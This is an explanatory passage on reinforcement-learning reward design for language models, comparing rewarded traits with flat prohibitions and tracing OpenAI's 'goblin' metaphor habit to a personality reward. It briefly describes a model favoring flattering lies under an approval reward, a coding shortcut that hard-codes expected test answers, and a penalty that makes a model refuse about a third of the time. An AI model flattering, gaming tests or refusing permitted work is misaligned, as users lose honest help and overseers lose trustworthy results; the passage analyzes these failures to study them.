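In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the main experiment with open models and their own data, because OpenAI had not released its data. After 100 steps of GRPO, GPT-OSS-20B improved on the traits in new subjects, on other alignment tests and under harmful persona prompts. Two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small, improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for these newer models, which also had less room to improve.

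Both studies show that rewarding good traits can affect behavior the training never covered, at least in some models. They don't show that this works better than penalizing the corresponding faults, because neither study trained a model on prohibitions alone for comparison.

### Reasons or flat prohibitions

These results bear on whether to explain to a model what matters or forbid specific acts. The main argument for explaining is that it covers more cases. A list of bans applies only to acts its author foresaw, but a model that has learned why an act is wrong can recognize an unlisted act with the same fault. Explanations also give the model grounds for choosing among permitted replies, so its choice depends less on the reference model's tendencies.

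*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) tested whether models could work out good behavior from one principle, "do what's best for humanity". The largest models generalized well from it, but detailed principles still gave better control over particular harms.

Describing good behavior may not be enough to produce it. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about well-behaved AI systems before the later training stages. On realistic chat and agent tests, it scored about the same as a model trained on documents about badly behaved AI systems. The trait experiments rewarded the model's own conduct, which may explain why they had more effect.

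The case for a few flat prohibitions rests on the weaknesses of rewarding values. If honesty earns 5 points and a flattering lie earns 6 from a model of user approval, training favors the lie. Under a constraint, training raises the penalty's multiplier until lies are rare enough, whatever they earn elsewhere. A prohibition is also easier to check, because a grader only has to recognize the act, not judge how well the model weighed its reasons. And a flat penalty adds no preference among permitted replies, whereas every positive reward can make some incidental feature of good replies more common.

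Flat prohibitions therefore work best for a small number of acts that are easy to recognize and never acceptable. For flattery, evasiveness or padded prose, a checker cannot draw a sharp line and the right replacement varies with the prompt, so a description of the wanted behavior guides training better.

### The goblin episode

All of these remedies assume that the trainer knows what caused the habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that looked like something to ban but came from a positive reward. The company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%.

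The habit was concentrated in conversations where users had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. These produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent per reply there as elsewhere. To find the cause, OpenAI compared training replies that contained the creature words with replies to the same task that did not. The reward for a nerdy style stood out, giving higher scores to the replies with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets.

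The trainer applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI also found many replies with goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data. Imitating earlier models' replies can strengthen a habit even after the original reward is gone.

OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigation found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction against the habit to the model's prompt in Codex, its coding product. OpenAI says that retiring the personality in mid-March made GPT-5.4 Thinking mention creatures less often. GPT-5.5 never launched with the personality but still mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4, so retiring the personality was not enough by itself.

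A penalty on the word "goblin" would have left the reward for creatures in place. The investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, any of which could have replaced goblins. Removing the reward stops training from encouraging any of them, although it cannot undo what the model has already learned.

### Three ways to forbid reply A

The five-reply example lets us compare three reward specifications exactly. The first subtracts the same classifier score as before. That score is slightly lower for the refusal than for B, C and D. The second gives −1 to A and 0 to every other reply. The third adds MARA bonuses to the second, with B, C and D as the good replies. All three use a β of 0.005, and the table shows their optimal policies.

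| Specification | A (forbidden) | B | C | D | E (a refusal) | Entropy | KL cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.120 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 1.22 | 0 |
| Graded penalty | under 0.001 | 0.434 | 0.173 | 0.072 | 0.320 | 1.22 | 1.01 |
| Flat penalty | under 0.001 | 0.600 | 0.240 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 1.05 | 0.69 |
| Flat penalty with bonuses | under 0.001 | 0.323 | 0.323 | 0.323 | 0.032 | 1.21 | 0.95 |

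All three eliminate A, so a trainer who measures only violations would see no difference. Entropy is misleading because it is highest for the graded penalty, which makes the model refuse about a third of the time. KL divergence is a better measure of the problem. Obeying the rule requires 0.69 nats, and the graded penalty adds another 0.32 that the trainer never intended.

The bonuses add 0.25 nats, this time on purpose. This is an improvement if D is another good answer, because the third specification then gives the most useful variety. But if D is the coding shortcut from the earlier example, which stores the expected test answers in the program, the bonuses make the model cheat more than three times as often as it does under the flat penalty.

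Training may not reach these optima, because ordinary gradient steps favor B under the flat penalty. The bonuses are below 0.01 at this β, while the penalty is 1, so they would do little to change this. A trainer who wants the distribution in the last row would need to keep training long after violations become rare, or use a method that does not favor replies that are already likely.

### Checking what replaced the forbidden behavior

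A falling violation rate shows only that the forbidden behavior is going away. A few inexpensive checks can show what is replacing it:

- Sample from the reference model, discard the violations, and compare what remains with the trained model's replies to the same prompts.
- Count refusals, "I don't know" answers, very short replies and any samples that the scoring program discards, separately for each kind of prompt.
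- Look for words, openings and arguments that have become more common, including on prompts unrelated to the prohibition.
- Repeat the run with another random seed. If the same favorite returns, suspect the reward or the reference model. If the favorite changes, suspect sampling noise.
- For each reward in use, compare the scores of replies with and without the new habit on the same task.
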